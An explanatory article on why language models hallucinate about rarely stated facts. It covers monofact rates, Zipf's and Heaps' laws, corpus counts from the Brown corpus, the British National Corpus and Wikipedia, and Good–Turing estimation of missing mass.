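# Rare facts, Zipf's law and hallucination in language models

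## What a rare fact is, and what it means for a language model to be confident

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. How reliably they answer a factual question depends in part on how often that text mentions the fact. Albert Einstein's birthday, 14 March, appears in encyclopedias, biographies and quizzes, and models seldom get it wrong. If a woman's date of birth appears only in one local obituary, a model asked for it may well give a date in the same format and tone, but that date will probably be wrong.

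The contrast comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They also asked about someone less famous, the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because he was born in the autumn.

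Because a language model is a probability distribution, it is normal for it to output three different birthdays for one man, though this would be strange for a database.

### From probabilities to statements

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. In practice it does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". A model might give probability 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Multiplying such numbers along a text gives the probability of the whole:

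p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given": the last factor is the probability of the final word given all the words before it.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers fit the model to a large body of text. At each position in the text, the model computes a probability distribution for the next token. It then incurs a penalty called the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty.

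This example applies the penalty to a date, treating it as a single token, ignoring leap years and using natural logarithms. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.90 whichever date comes next. A model that puts 0.9 on one favourite date and divides the rest evenly among the other 364 has a loss of 0.11 when the favourite is right and 8.20 when it is wrong. Favouring one date this strongly gives a lower average loss only if the favourite is right more than about 28 per cent of the time. For a person whose birthday the model has no information about, a favourite would be right about once in 365, so the even spread has a much lower average loss.

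The system writes by sampling. It draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. It answers questions the same way. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a good model, given "Who wrote the book The Origin of Species?", puts high probability on "Charles" and then, after "Charles", on "Darwin". Given a question about the woman in the obituary, the model may assign almost the same probability to every day of the year. It still picks a date, and the finished sentence doesn't show how evenly the probability was spread.

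So a model can predict well and still write falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2024) illustrate this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* with an invented sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" and "salad" are both excellent suggestions for a phone keyboard to offer after "tuna". But if a program composes such a sentence from a plausible person, place and day, the sentence is almost certainly false.

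Pretraining produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust this model using example answers, human ratings and other signals, so that it is helpful and produces fewer false statements.

### Arbitrary facts, monofacts and hallucinations

A systematic fact follows from a rule. Kalai and Vempala's example is that 572 is smaller than 120,523, which a model that has learned how numbers work can get right without having seen that pair in training. An arbitrary fact can't be worked out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language summary of the research, illustrates the difference with pet photographs. A program can learn to separate cats from dogs if it has enough labelled pictures, but no number of pictures will teach it to tell a pet's birthday from a photograph.

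In the theory, the division is clean because each question's correct answer is an independent random draw. Real facts are less clear-cut. For example, a man named Noël is more likely than most people to have been born in late December. But birthdays still come close to being independent random draws.

A language model is most likely to get a fact wrong when the fact is both arbitrary and rare, because the model then has neither a rule nor repetition to draw on. Einstein's birthday is arbitrary, but repetition makes it easy to learn. The sum of two particular nine-digit numbers may never appear in the training data, but the rules of addition determine it.

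The rarest facts in the training data are monofacts, which appear there exactly once and so have had one exposure each. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training observations. Suppose a tiny training set contains ten statements of birthdays: six of Einstein's, two of Marie Curie's, and one each for two other people. The monofact rate is 2/10, because the divisor is the ten observations, not the four distinct facts. When facts take the form of answers to prompts, Kalai and colleagues call this the singleton rate, and they don't count "I don't know" replies as appearances. Statisticians use this fraction to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is not in the training data.

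Whether a fact counts as appearing once depends partly on whether duplicate text was removed. Kalai and Vempala note that the people who assemble training data put effort into removing duplicates, so an obituary that ten websites copied word for word may appear only once in the data.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT listed "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" among the common meanings, and the other two invented different ones. A hallucination must be plausible, so gibberish is a different kind of error. Some researchers also count statements that nothing in the training data or the user's prompt supports, even if they are true. Under the first definition, a correct blind guess at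 someone's birthday is not a hallucination.

A model can abstain instead of guessing, with a reply such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. Its response to a question with one right answer can therefore be correct, wrong or an abstention. A model can make fewer errors without learning any new facts if it abstains on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

### Zipf's law

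Rare items can be numerous enough to matter as a group. The classic description of this pattern concerns words. Jean-Baptiste Estoup, a French stenographer, reported it early in the twentieth century, and the linguist George Kingsley Zipf made it famous, as Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, recount. Count every distinct word in a long text and rank the words from the most frequent down. Zipf's law is the rule of thumb that a word's frequency is about proportional to one divided by its rank, so that the second word occurs half as often as the first and the third a third as often. In the more general form,

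f(r) = C / rᵃ

where f(r) is the number of occurrences of the word at rank r, C is a constant that depends on the text, and the exponent a is close to 1 for ordinary prose. With a equal to 1 and a top word that occurs 100,000 times, the formula gives these counts:

| Rank | Expected count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 |

If the list stops at rank 100,000, the top ten words make up about 24 per cent of the text. The bottom 50,000 words, with an expected count of one or two each, together make up about 6 per cent. This lower end is called the long tail, a very large number of items that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the total. Real text follows the formula only roughly and departs from it at both ends, but its word frequencies are still very uneven. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* cites an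 estimate that 0.3 per cent of distinct English words account for half of all word occurrences.

Applying Zipf's law to facts takes an extra step, because a rare fact can be made up of common words. An obituary may use only common words, such as "born", "May" and "beloved", and still record a date that no other text records. Word counts alone therefore cannot show how many such facts appear only once. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) find no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient, and sort the field by language, culture, specialism and time. The statistical arguments about facts that appear only once depend only on frequency.

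### Calibration

Suppose a forecaster announces each evening the probability of rain for the next day. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 10 per cent of the days given a 10 per cent chance, about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance, and so on. If it rains on only 20 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance, the forecaster is miscalibrated by 10 percentage points at that level. The statistician A. P. Dawid gave this account in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), and writers on language models still use it.

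Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so nobody can check it from one day's forecast. Dawid points out that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, though the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A model that assigns a probability of 1/365 to every date for every stranger's birthday is likewise calibrated. But if it samples one date for each of 365 strangers and states it without hedging, about 364 of the statements will be false.

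Pretraining tends to push a model towards calibration, even though calibration is not an explicit objective. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model assigns 70 per cent probability to its top answer on each of a batch of questions, but only 60 per cent of those answers are right. Lowering those probabilities somewhat would reduce the log loss. Training that minimises log loss should therefore make this correction, provided it is easy for the model to learn. Post-training often optimises for other goals, so the argument does not carry over to the finished chatbot.

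Kalai and Vempala observe that calibration for single tokens is a weak requirement, since old models that predicted each word from the previous two met it but wrote mostly gibberish. A calibration condition that bears on hallucination has to concern the facts a text asserts, and defining it formally takes some care.

### Three meanings of confidence

People who call a model "confident" may mean any of three quantities, and the quantities can come apart.

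One measure of a model's confidence is the probability of a sentence, out of everything the model might write. This number is tiny for almost any sentence, true or false, because there are so many other things to write. For example, a model starting from a blank page might produce "Albert Einstein was born on 14 March" once in ten million texts (an invented figure). The figure is low mostly because texts seldom open with Einstein's birthday, so it doesn't show that the model is uncertain about the date.

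The probability of an answer once someone has asked the question is different from the probability of the question and answer together. The probability of both together is the probability of the question times the probability of the answer given the question. For Einstein, the probability of the answer given the question might be 0.98. For the woman in the obituary, the question is very improbable, which makes any sentence about her improbable too. But once someone has asked the question, the probability of the answer could still be anything from about 1/365 to nearly 1, depending on what the model retained from its one exposure. A fact's rarity in the text therefore doesn't determine by definition how sure the model is when asked about it, so theory and experiment are needed to find out how the two are related.

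One answer can have many wordings, and Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. To estimate the model's confidence, they ask it the same question many times, group the replies by meaning, and take the share of the largest group. If 14 of 20 replies mean "14 March", the model's confidence in that date is about 0.7. Abstentions can be counted too, because the model also gives some probability to "I don't know".

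A model also expresses confidence through its wording, as in "She was born on 3 July", "I think it was in July" or "I am 60 per cent sure", and this is the only confidence readers see. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares four signals: the model's token probabilities, the frequency of an answer over repeated samples, a percentage that the model states, and the hedging words it uses. The first two estimate the answer probability, while the last two express confidence to a reader. For the hedges, the researchers recruited ten people in each of seven languages, who marked a lower and an upper bound on how likely the model seemed to think its answer was. They chose bounds because readers take a word like "probably" as a range and disagree on where the range lies.

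The way a model generates text does not guarantee that the confidence it expresses matches the probability it gives its answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies disagree about which of the two is better calibrated. The worrying case is when a model states without qualification, "She was born on 3 July", after giving that date a probability of 1 in 365.

The evidence on how often rare facts lead to that case comes from counts from text, statistical theory, controlled training experiments, measurements on trained models, and the behaviour of deployed systems. The counts come first because the theory depends on how many facts appear only once.

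## How many words, names and facts appear only once in text

The best measurements of rarity in text concern words, because linguists were counting words long before anyone tried to count facts. The Brown corpus, a much-studied collection of American English, has about a million running words but only 53,076 distinct ones. Baroni (2006), in *Distributions in text*, reports that 24,374 of these, or 46 per cent, occur only once. Some are ordinary words, such as "parentheses" and "Salaries" (Baroni counted capitalised forms separately, so "salaries" is a different word).

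The words that appear only once make up 2.4 per cent of the text's total word count, while the ten most common words make up 23 per cent.

### Words in larger collections

Words that occur only once remain common in larger collections, even though each rare word has more chances to recur. The written part of the British National Corpus is about 87 times as long as the Brown corpus, yet 46 per cent of its distinct words occur only once. The share is 35 per cent in the spoken part, which has about ten million running words. Baroni suggests that speech may have a less varied vocabulary.

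Words that occur only once make up a smaller share of the text as a corpus grows. In the written part of the British National Corpus, a distinct word occurs 146 times on average, which puts the one-off words at about 0.3 per cent of the running words, compared with 2.4 per cent in the smaller Brown corpus.

Zipf's law, taken literally, predicts that half of all distinct words occur once. Dębowski (2023), in *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models*, gives the argument. Suppose a text has v distinct words, and the word at rank r occurs v/r times, rounded down. A word then occurs at least twice only if its rank is v/2 or better, which leaves the lower half of the list with one occurrence each. By the same reasoning, the number of words that occur exactly k times is

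v / (k(k + 1))

Under Zipf's law, 50 per cent of distinct words in a text appear once, 17 per cent twice and 8 per cent three times. In the Brown corpus, the figures are 46, 14 and 8 per cent.

The agreement is partly luck, because the share of distinct words that occur only once changes with the length of the text. Fan measured this share in *An Asymptotic Model for the English Hapax/Vocabulary Ratio* (2010) by adding randomly chosen blocks of the British National Corpus until the whole corpus was included. Fan counted inflected forms such as "go" and "went" as one word but kept numbers and codes. The share began at 46 per cent, fell to 39 per cent after about 3.8 million words, and then rose to 45 per cent by the end, when 154,403 of 346,578 distinct words had occurred once. Cvrček describes the same early fall in *How Large is the Core of Language?* Almost every word in a corpus of a few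 sentences occurs only once, and the share drops as the corpus grows to a few million words.

To see why the share rises again, Fan examined 1,000 of the one-off words:

| Kind of one-off word | Number in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Names of people, organisations, places and brands | 416 |
| Dictionary words | 232 |
| Strings of letters, or of letters and digits | 161 |
| Numbers | 123 |
| Misspellings | 50 |
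| Foreign words and interjections | 18 |

As text accumulates, most dictionary words appear a second time, while new names, numbers and misspellings keep arriving. Fan concludes that in an endless text the share of distinct words that appear only once would approach 100 per cent, and a computer simulation reached 99.9 per cent. But the simulation added six random strings to every 94 words drawn from a single novel, whereas Fan estimates that real text has about six such words in 4,200. With a fixed vocabulary and a steady supply of random strings, the result was almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence of how fast the share would rise in real text. The sample is better evidence, and the names in it matter here because people ask chatbots about obscure people and places far more often than about misspellings.

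Vocabulary also keeps growing. Heaps' law, another rule of thumb, puts the number of distinct words at

v = C nᵝ

where n is the number of running words, C is a constant (a different one from the C in Zipf's law) and β is less than 1. Dębowski cites typical values of β of about 0.8, and 0.6 for spoken texts. With β at 0.8, ten times as much text contains about 6.3 times as many distinct words. With β at 0.6, it contains about four times as many.

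Fan's counts grow more slowly than either, perhaps because merging inflected forms removes many rare words. Random samples of ten million words had about 104,000 distinct words on average, and the full hundred million had 3.3 times as many. With that increase in size, the number of words that appeared only once grew from about 42,000 to 154,000, but their share of the total word count fell from 0.42 to about 0.15 per cent.

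### Where Zipf's law fits badly

In the Brown corpus, Zipf's law doesn't match the counts at either end of the frequency list. "The" occurs 62,642 times, so with an exponent of 1 the second most common word, "of", should occur 31,321 times, but it occurs 35,971 times. At rank 28,702, where the words that occur only once begin, the formula gives 2.2 occurrences.

If the law is fitted to the middle of the list instead, the commonest words usually turn out slightly rarer than it predicts, as *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) notes. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot corrected for this by adding a constant to the rank:

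f(r) = C / (r + b)ᵃ

With b at about 2.7, the curve flattens near the top and hardly changes further down. But grammatical words such as "of" follow a power law only over the first ranks, after which their frequency falls quickly, while nouns tend to fit better further down the list.

The usual graph of frequency against rank also makes the law seem to fit better than it does, because researchers normally take both numbers from the same text (Piantadosi 2014, *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*). Even if every word in a language were equally probable, some would occur more often than others by chance, and ranking them by those counts would produce a neat downward slope. Piantadosi instead divides the occurrences of each word at random between two halves, then takes the rank from one half and the frequency from the other. When he did this with the American National Corpus, Mandelbrot's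 formula still accounted for almost all the variation in frequency, but the remaining errors formed a pattern, with a long dip among the rare words and smaller wiggles among the common ones. He calls the distribution "near-Zipfian" and doubts that any simple formula is strictly right.

Zipf's law fits rare words poorly, which matters most for counting words that appear only once, and the fit gets worse in large collections. *Beyond the Zipf-Mandelbrot law in quantitative linguistics* reports on a corpus of 183 million words, 448,359 of them distinct. Zipf's law held down to about rank 6,000, after which frequencies fell faster, so nearly 99 per cent of the distinct words fell outside the range where the law held. Dębowski adds that the tail depends on who wrote the text, and is steeper for a single author than for a mixture of many. A web crawl has millions of authors, so nobody can calculate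 how many words appear in it only once from Zipf's formula and the count of the most common word.

### Names in Wikipedia

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) prepared a version of English Wikipedia for training small language models. They marked each mention they found of an entity, meaning a person, place, organisation, event or other thing with an identifier in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. The text has 3.6 billion tokens, with 400 million marked mentions of 7.3 million entities.

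They combined three methods. Hyperlinks, which Wikipedia's editors insert by hand, gave 115 million mentions. Entity linking, in which a program uses the surrounding words to identify the entity a name refers to, gave 203 million. Coreference resolution, in which a program connects expressions such as "the team" or "their" to an earlier name, gave 310 million. The figures add up to more than 400 million because the methods often found the same mention.

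This is how many entities have a given number of hyperlinks pointing to them:

| Hyperlinks to the entity | Number of entities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 993,000 |
| 2 to 10 | 2.2 million |
| 11 to 100 | 967,000 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 141,000 |
| More than 1,000 | 13,000 |

The table covers about 4.3 million linked entities. Of these, 74 per cent have ten links or fewer, but together they account for at most a fifth of all hyperlinks.

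The 993,000 entities with only one link are 23 per cent of the 4.3 million linked entities. Their links make up 0.86 per cent of the 115 million hyperlinks, which is the chance that a hyperlink picked at random from the text is the only link to its target.

Only the second share resembles a monofact rate, because both divide by the number of observations. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is one not yet seen, and a draw from text is far more likely to mention Einstein than an obscure village. A list of distinct entities gives the two equal weight. Using the 23 per cent as a monofact rate would therefore overestimate it by a factor of about 27. The two shares also differ in the Brown corpus, where words that appear only once make up 46 per cent of distinct words but 2.4 per cent of running words.

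The 0.86 per cent figure counts links to entities, not statements of facts, so even this isn't a monofact rate for Wikipedia. Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention of an entity in an article, so an entity's link count is closer to the number of articles that mention it than to its total number of mentions. An entity with a single link may have its own article with twenty facts that appear nowhere else. A city with thousands of links may have had a deputy mayor in 1931 whose name appears only once in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's monofact rate could therefore be much higher than 0.86 per cent.

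In the Brown corpus, 92 per cent of distinct three-word sequences occur only once, compared with 46 per cent of single words, because combinations are rarer than their parts. Facts may also tend to appear only once, since each combines at least two things and a relation between them. The comparison is loose, though, because a fact can recur in different words.

### Why facts are harder to count

Before counting facts, a researcher has to decide when two passages state the same fact. "She was born on 3 July 1970" and "she turned 40 on 3 July 2010" give the same date of birth in different words, so a program that looks for the first wording misses the second.

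References to a named person or organization are also hard to count with a text search. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of the Wikipedia article on Josh Allen, a quarterback for the Buffalo Bills. The text refers to his club by its full name, then as "Buffalo" and then as "the team". A little later, it uses "Buffalo" to mean the city. A search for the full name misses two of these references to the club, while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the reference to the city.

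Most researchers who count facts in large text collections estimate the number by looking for two entities that appear close together. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, searched English Wikipedia for sentences that contained both entities in a known fact. If a sentence mentioned both the Boeing 747 and Boeing Commercial Airplanes, they counted it as stating who makes the aircraft. They accepted alternative names, ignored capitalization and reduced words to their dictionary forms.

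The shortcut can both overcount and undercount. It would count "Marie Curie left Warsaw for Paris" as a statement that she was born in Warsaw, although the sentence doesn't say where she was born. If one sentence names her and the next says "she was born in Warsaw", the program misses a real statement. Christoph and colleagues accept that they miss some occurrences, but expect the counts to be good enough to show which facts are more frequent than others. That is reasonable for comparing how models handle common and uncommon facts, which was their purpose. The counts are less useful for identifying monofacts, because an error of one can change whether a fact qualifies.

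Gottesman and colleagues used longer passages, averaging about 340 tokens, and counted those in which both entities appear. Longer passages capture more facts that are spread over several sentences, but they also include more pairs of entities that appear together by chance. The study's entity annotations at least make it possible to recognise "she" or "the team" as one of the two entities.

They also tested how much the annotations improve on searching for names. For 1,000 entities, ranging from rarely to heavily linked, they retrieved passages by each method. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model then judged whether each passage, or a sample of up to 100 per entity, really mentioned the entity. The measure was precision, the share of retrieved passages that are correct:

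| Search method | Precision when retrieving many passages |
|---|---|
| Entity annotations | 97 per cent or more |
| Exact name, matching capitals | 84 per cent |
| Name and alternative names, ignoring capitals | 27 per cent |

Adding alternative names is meant to catch passages that the main name misses, but some of these names, such as "City of Light" and "The Queen City" for Buffalo, also appear in passages about other places. The annotations found more correct passages than the other method for 66 to 80 per cent of entities, depending on which method they were compared with. For rarely linked entities the advantage was usually only a few passages, but a few passages can be the difference between one mention and four.

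The test is less informative about pronouns because the judging model saw one passage at a time and had trouble identifying Donald Trump when a passage referred to him only as "his". Leaving out coreference resolution therefore barely changed the scores. Pronouns may be a smaller problem for the rarest facts anyway. Gottesman and colleagues examined facts from trivia questions whose two entities had appeared together between one and ten times, and the text always named both entities explicitly.

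### Duplicates and repeated training

Removing duplicate text usually raises the monofact rate, because it can turn repeated facts into monofacts and it reduces the total number of statements. In the earlier example, two of the ten birthday statements were monofacts, a rate of 20 per cent. Suppose one of those two comes from an obituary, and nine more websites copy it word for word. The collection then has 19 statements and only one monofact, so the rate drops to 1/19, or about 5 per cent. Deleting the nine copies brings it back to 20 per cent.

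Software that looks for copied wording won't catch every repeat. If a journalist rewrites the obituary in new words, both versions stay in, and the woman's birthday is stated twice. Discarding a page because it nearly matches another also removes any fact that only the discarded page contained.

Developers sometimes train a model on the same text several times, which increases the model's exposures to each fact without changing how often the fact appears in the text. Gottesman and colleagues trained some of their models on six passes through Wikipedia. If Wikipedia stated a birthday once, those models were exposed to it six times, but it was still a monofact because it appeared only once in the source.

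### The missing figure for the web

Nobody appears to have published a monofact rate for a web-scale corpus, the kind of collection on which companies train large models.

Computing power alone doesn't explain the gap. Entity linking and coreference resolution for LMEnt took eight graphics processors five days. Gottesman and colleagues note that modern training sets often exceed ten trillion tokens, which is roughly 2,800 times as much text as LMEnt contains. At the same speed, eight processors would need about 38 years to process that much text, but a large AI company could afford to use 8,000, which would need two weeks.

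Deciding what to count is the harder part. Entity linking identifies the people and things mentioned in a passage, but someone would still have to extract the facts about them and match paraphrases of the same fact. The monofact rate also differs by kind of fact within a single corpus, because text often repeats the capitals of countries but rarely if ever gives most private citizens' birthdays.

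A sample might be enough to estimate the monofact rate for one kind of fact, such as birthdays. A researcher could draw 1,000 statements of birthdays at random from the corpus, search the rest of it for each one, and use the share with no second statement as the estimate. But the estimate would be too high if the search missed paraphrases, and too low if it confused people who share a name and a birthday. Many researchers who study how models learn facts avoid this problem by writing artificial training data, in which they know exactly how often each fact appears.

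## Estimating how much has not been seen, and why more text helps slowly

The number of facts that appear once in a collection gives an estimate of how much the collection leaves out. Alan Turing found this during the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, retell the story from an account by Turing's colleague I. J. Good. Part of each Enigma key was a three-letter sequence, which someone picked from a book that listed all such sequences in random order. Some entries tended to be picked repeatedly, such as one at the top of a page where the binding had a crease. Turing had a sample of used entries and wanted to know the probability that the current, unknown entry was one of them.

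Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published the method with Turing's permission and described it in terms of animals. The share of animals that were the only one of their species in the catch, which corresponds to the monofact rate, estimates the probability that the next animal will belong to a new species. Statisticians now call it the Good–Turing estimate. Good tried it on four samples:

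| Sample | Observations | Distinct kinds | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths in a light trap | 15,609 | 240 | 35 | 0.2% |
| Words in American newspapers | 43,989 | 6,001 | 2,976 | 7% |
| Nouns in an essay by Macaulay | 8,045 | 2,048 | 990 | 12% |
| Chess openings in a 1951 magazine | 385 | 174 | 126 | 33% |

Good explained the newspaper figure using the example of a foreigner learning English. Someone who learned all 6,001 words in the sample would still find about 7 per cent of the words in later newspapers unfamiliar. Someone who skipped the 2,976 words that occurred only once would find nearly 12 per cent unfamiliar. Learning the rarer half of the vocabulary therefore helps the learner recognise only about another 5 per cent of running text.

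Butterfly collecting gave rise to a related problem. Alexander Steven Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya. In the early 1940s he asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he could expect from two more years. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. Fisher's answer was

118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … ≈ 75

The alternating signs come from a series expansion. Suppose a collector catches an average of λ butterflies of some species every two years. The chance of catching none in the first two years and at least one in the next two is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)). Expanding the second factor gives e^(−λ)(λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …). Multiplied by e^(−λ), the terms in the series are, apart from their signs, the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice, three times and so on in the first two years. Adding these terms, with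 their signs, over all species gives the sum above.

Corbet wanted to know the number of new species, while Turing wanted the probability of meeting something new. The number of unseen kinds is usually harder to estimate, because a great many very rare kinds can add almost nothing to that probability. The curve Good fitted to the chess openings implied a total of 1,132, but he thought the sample was too small to rely on that number.

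### Deriving the estimate

Suppose each observation is an independent draw from a fixed source, and a particular fact has probability p on each draw. The chance that it is still missing after n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, and if it is missing it adds p to the missing mass. Summing over all facts gives

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

The same fact appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws could be the one that produces it. Summing over facts and dividing by n gives

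expected monofact rate = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The second formula is the first with n − 1 in place of n. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) mentions one way to see why, which is to hide one observation and check whether its fact appears among the other n − 1. The fact is absent only if it appeared once in the whole sample. The monofact rate is therefore the share of observations that would be new to the rest of the sample.

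Subtracting the first formula from the second leaves Σ p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1/n times the expected total probability of the facts that appear exactly once. A total probability can't exceed 1, so the two expectations differ by at most 1/n. With a million observations, the estimate is too high on average by at most one in a million.

We can work the method by hand on the earlier sample of ten birthday statements, which has six for Einstein, two for Marie Curie and one each for two other people. If we hide one of Einstein's or Curie's statements, at least one of the remaining nine still gives the same birthday. Only the two single statements give birthdays that appear nowhere else in the sample, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10.

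Now suppose the source contains only these four facts, with the same proportions as the sample. The formulas for ten draws give:

| Fact | Probability p | Contribution to expected missing mass | Contribution to expected monofact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthday | 0.6 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Curie's birthday | 0.2 | 2.15% | 2.68% |
| The other two together | 0.1 each | 6.97% | 7.75% |
| Total | | 9.13% | 10.45% |

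The averages differ by 1.3 percentage points, well under the limit of 10, but the estimate can still be badly wrong for one small sample. This sample contains all four facts, so its missing mass is zero, while the estimate is 20 per cent.

### How far off the estimate can be

In large samples, McAllester and Schapire proved, the missing mass is unlikely to be much higher than the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

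missing mass ≤ monofact rate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n)

With 95 per cent confidence, the added term is about 9.2/√n, which is 9 percentage points for ten thousand observations, 0.9 for a million and 0.03 for a billion. The bound holds for any distribution, so it can be used without checking whether facts follow Zipf's law. The bound in the other direction was weaker by a factor of about the logarithm of n. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, later proved that the error is at most of the order of 1/√n in both directions, again for any distribution.

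No method can improve much on the Good–Turing estimate in the worst case. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n and proves that no estimator can get below 0.25/n. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.78/√n and 0.5/√n, so another estimator could reduce the worst-case error by about a third at most. With a million observations, the Good–Turing estimate's typical error in the worst case is only 0.08 percentage points.

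These are absolute errors. An error of 0.08 percentage points is small if 20 per cent of the probability is missing, but large if only 0.01 per cent is. Relative error depends much more on the distribution. Take a source whose facts have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The expected number of monofacts stays close to 1.4 as the sample grows. One sample might have none and another three, so the estimate can be zero or more than twice the right value, and collecting more data doesn't reduce the relative error.

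Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no other estimator's relative error shrinks to zero for every distribution as the sample grows, either. They start from the same halving probabilities and split each of the rarer facts into two unequal parts. Two sources that differ only in how they split the facts can produce identical samples, although the missing mass is 7/5 as large for one as for the other. An estimator uses only the sample, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. They prove only that, at a series of ever larger sample sizes, the relative error exceeds one part in ten thousand with a probability greater than one in ten thousand, though they made no serious effort to sharpen those numbers.

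Under a power law, even the relative error of the estimate shrinks as the sample grows, because the number of monofacts keeps rising. A count of k rare items typically varies by about √k, which is a smaller fraction of k when k is larger. For probabilities that fall as the rank to the power −a, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) finds that the relative error after n draws shrinks about as n^(−1/(2a)), which is close to the best any method could do. When a is 2, a million draws contain about 700 monofacts, and the estimate is typically within about 5 per cent of the true missing mass.

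The guarantees all assume independent draws from an unchanging source, but text doesn't meet that assumption. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme*, acknowledge that it may seem unrealistic for words, since each word depends on the ones before it. Facts also come in clusters. If one article gives a village's population twice and no other page gives it, the figure doesn't count as a monofact, and the estimate comes out too low. Removing duplicates raises the monofact rate and can make the estimate too high. The bounds above leave out both errors, which could easily be larger than the sampling error in a collection with billions of statements.

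### How fast the missing mass falls under a power law

The monofact rate describes a collection at its current size. Predicting how much a larger collection would leave out requires an assumption about how often different facts appear. Samuel Karlin worked out the power-law case in 1967, and *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) presents and extends his results.

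Suppose the fact at rank r has a probability proportional to r^(−a), with a greater than 1 and no end to the list. After n draws, nearly all the facts with probabilities well above 1/n have appeared, and nearly all those with probabilities well below 1/n have not. The boundary lies at a rank proportional to n^(1/a). The total probability of all facts beyond some rank R is proportional to R^(1−a). Putting the boundary in place of R gives

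missing mass ∝ n^(1/a − 1)

To halve the missing mass, a collection has to grow by a factor of 2^(a/(a−1)). The results in Gnedin and colleagues also give the constant in front, which makes it possible to calculate actual levels:

| Exponent a | Missing mass after a million draws | After a billion draws | Growth in data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.002% | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 0.09% | 8 times |
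| 1.2 | 11% | 3.5% | 64 times |
| 1.1 | 32% | 17% | 2,048 times |

Small changes in the exponent have large effects when it is close to 1. With an exponent of 1.1, a thousand times as much data reduces the missing mass by slightly less than half. If a developer with a billion statements of fact collects another nine billion from the same source, the missing mass falls from 17 to 14 per cent.

As the data grow, the share of distinct facts that appear only once tends to 1/a, so it approaches one half when a is 2 and 91 per cent when a is 1.1. But the missing mass goes to zero, because repeats of common facts make up more and more of the observations.

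For exponents just above 1 the share is close to 100 per cent, whereas the earlier calculation from Zipf's law gave one half. The results differ because the earlier calculation rounded each expected count down, which left out every word with an expected count below one. Under random sampling some of these words do appear, and an endless list has so many of them that they add a great many items seen only once.

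Fan's word counts from the British National Corpus allow a rough check, because three measurements would give the same value of 1/a if a power law held exactly. Between ten million and a hundred million words, the growth in distinct words implies a value of 0.52, and the growth in words that appeared only once implies 0.56. The share of distinct words that appeared only once, which should equal 1/a, was between 0.40 and 0.45. These values are close but not equal, as one would expect if real text follows the law only approximately. They correspond to exponents between about 1.8 and 2.5.

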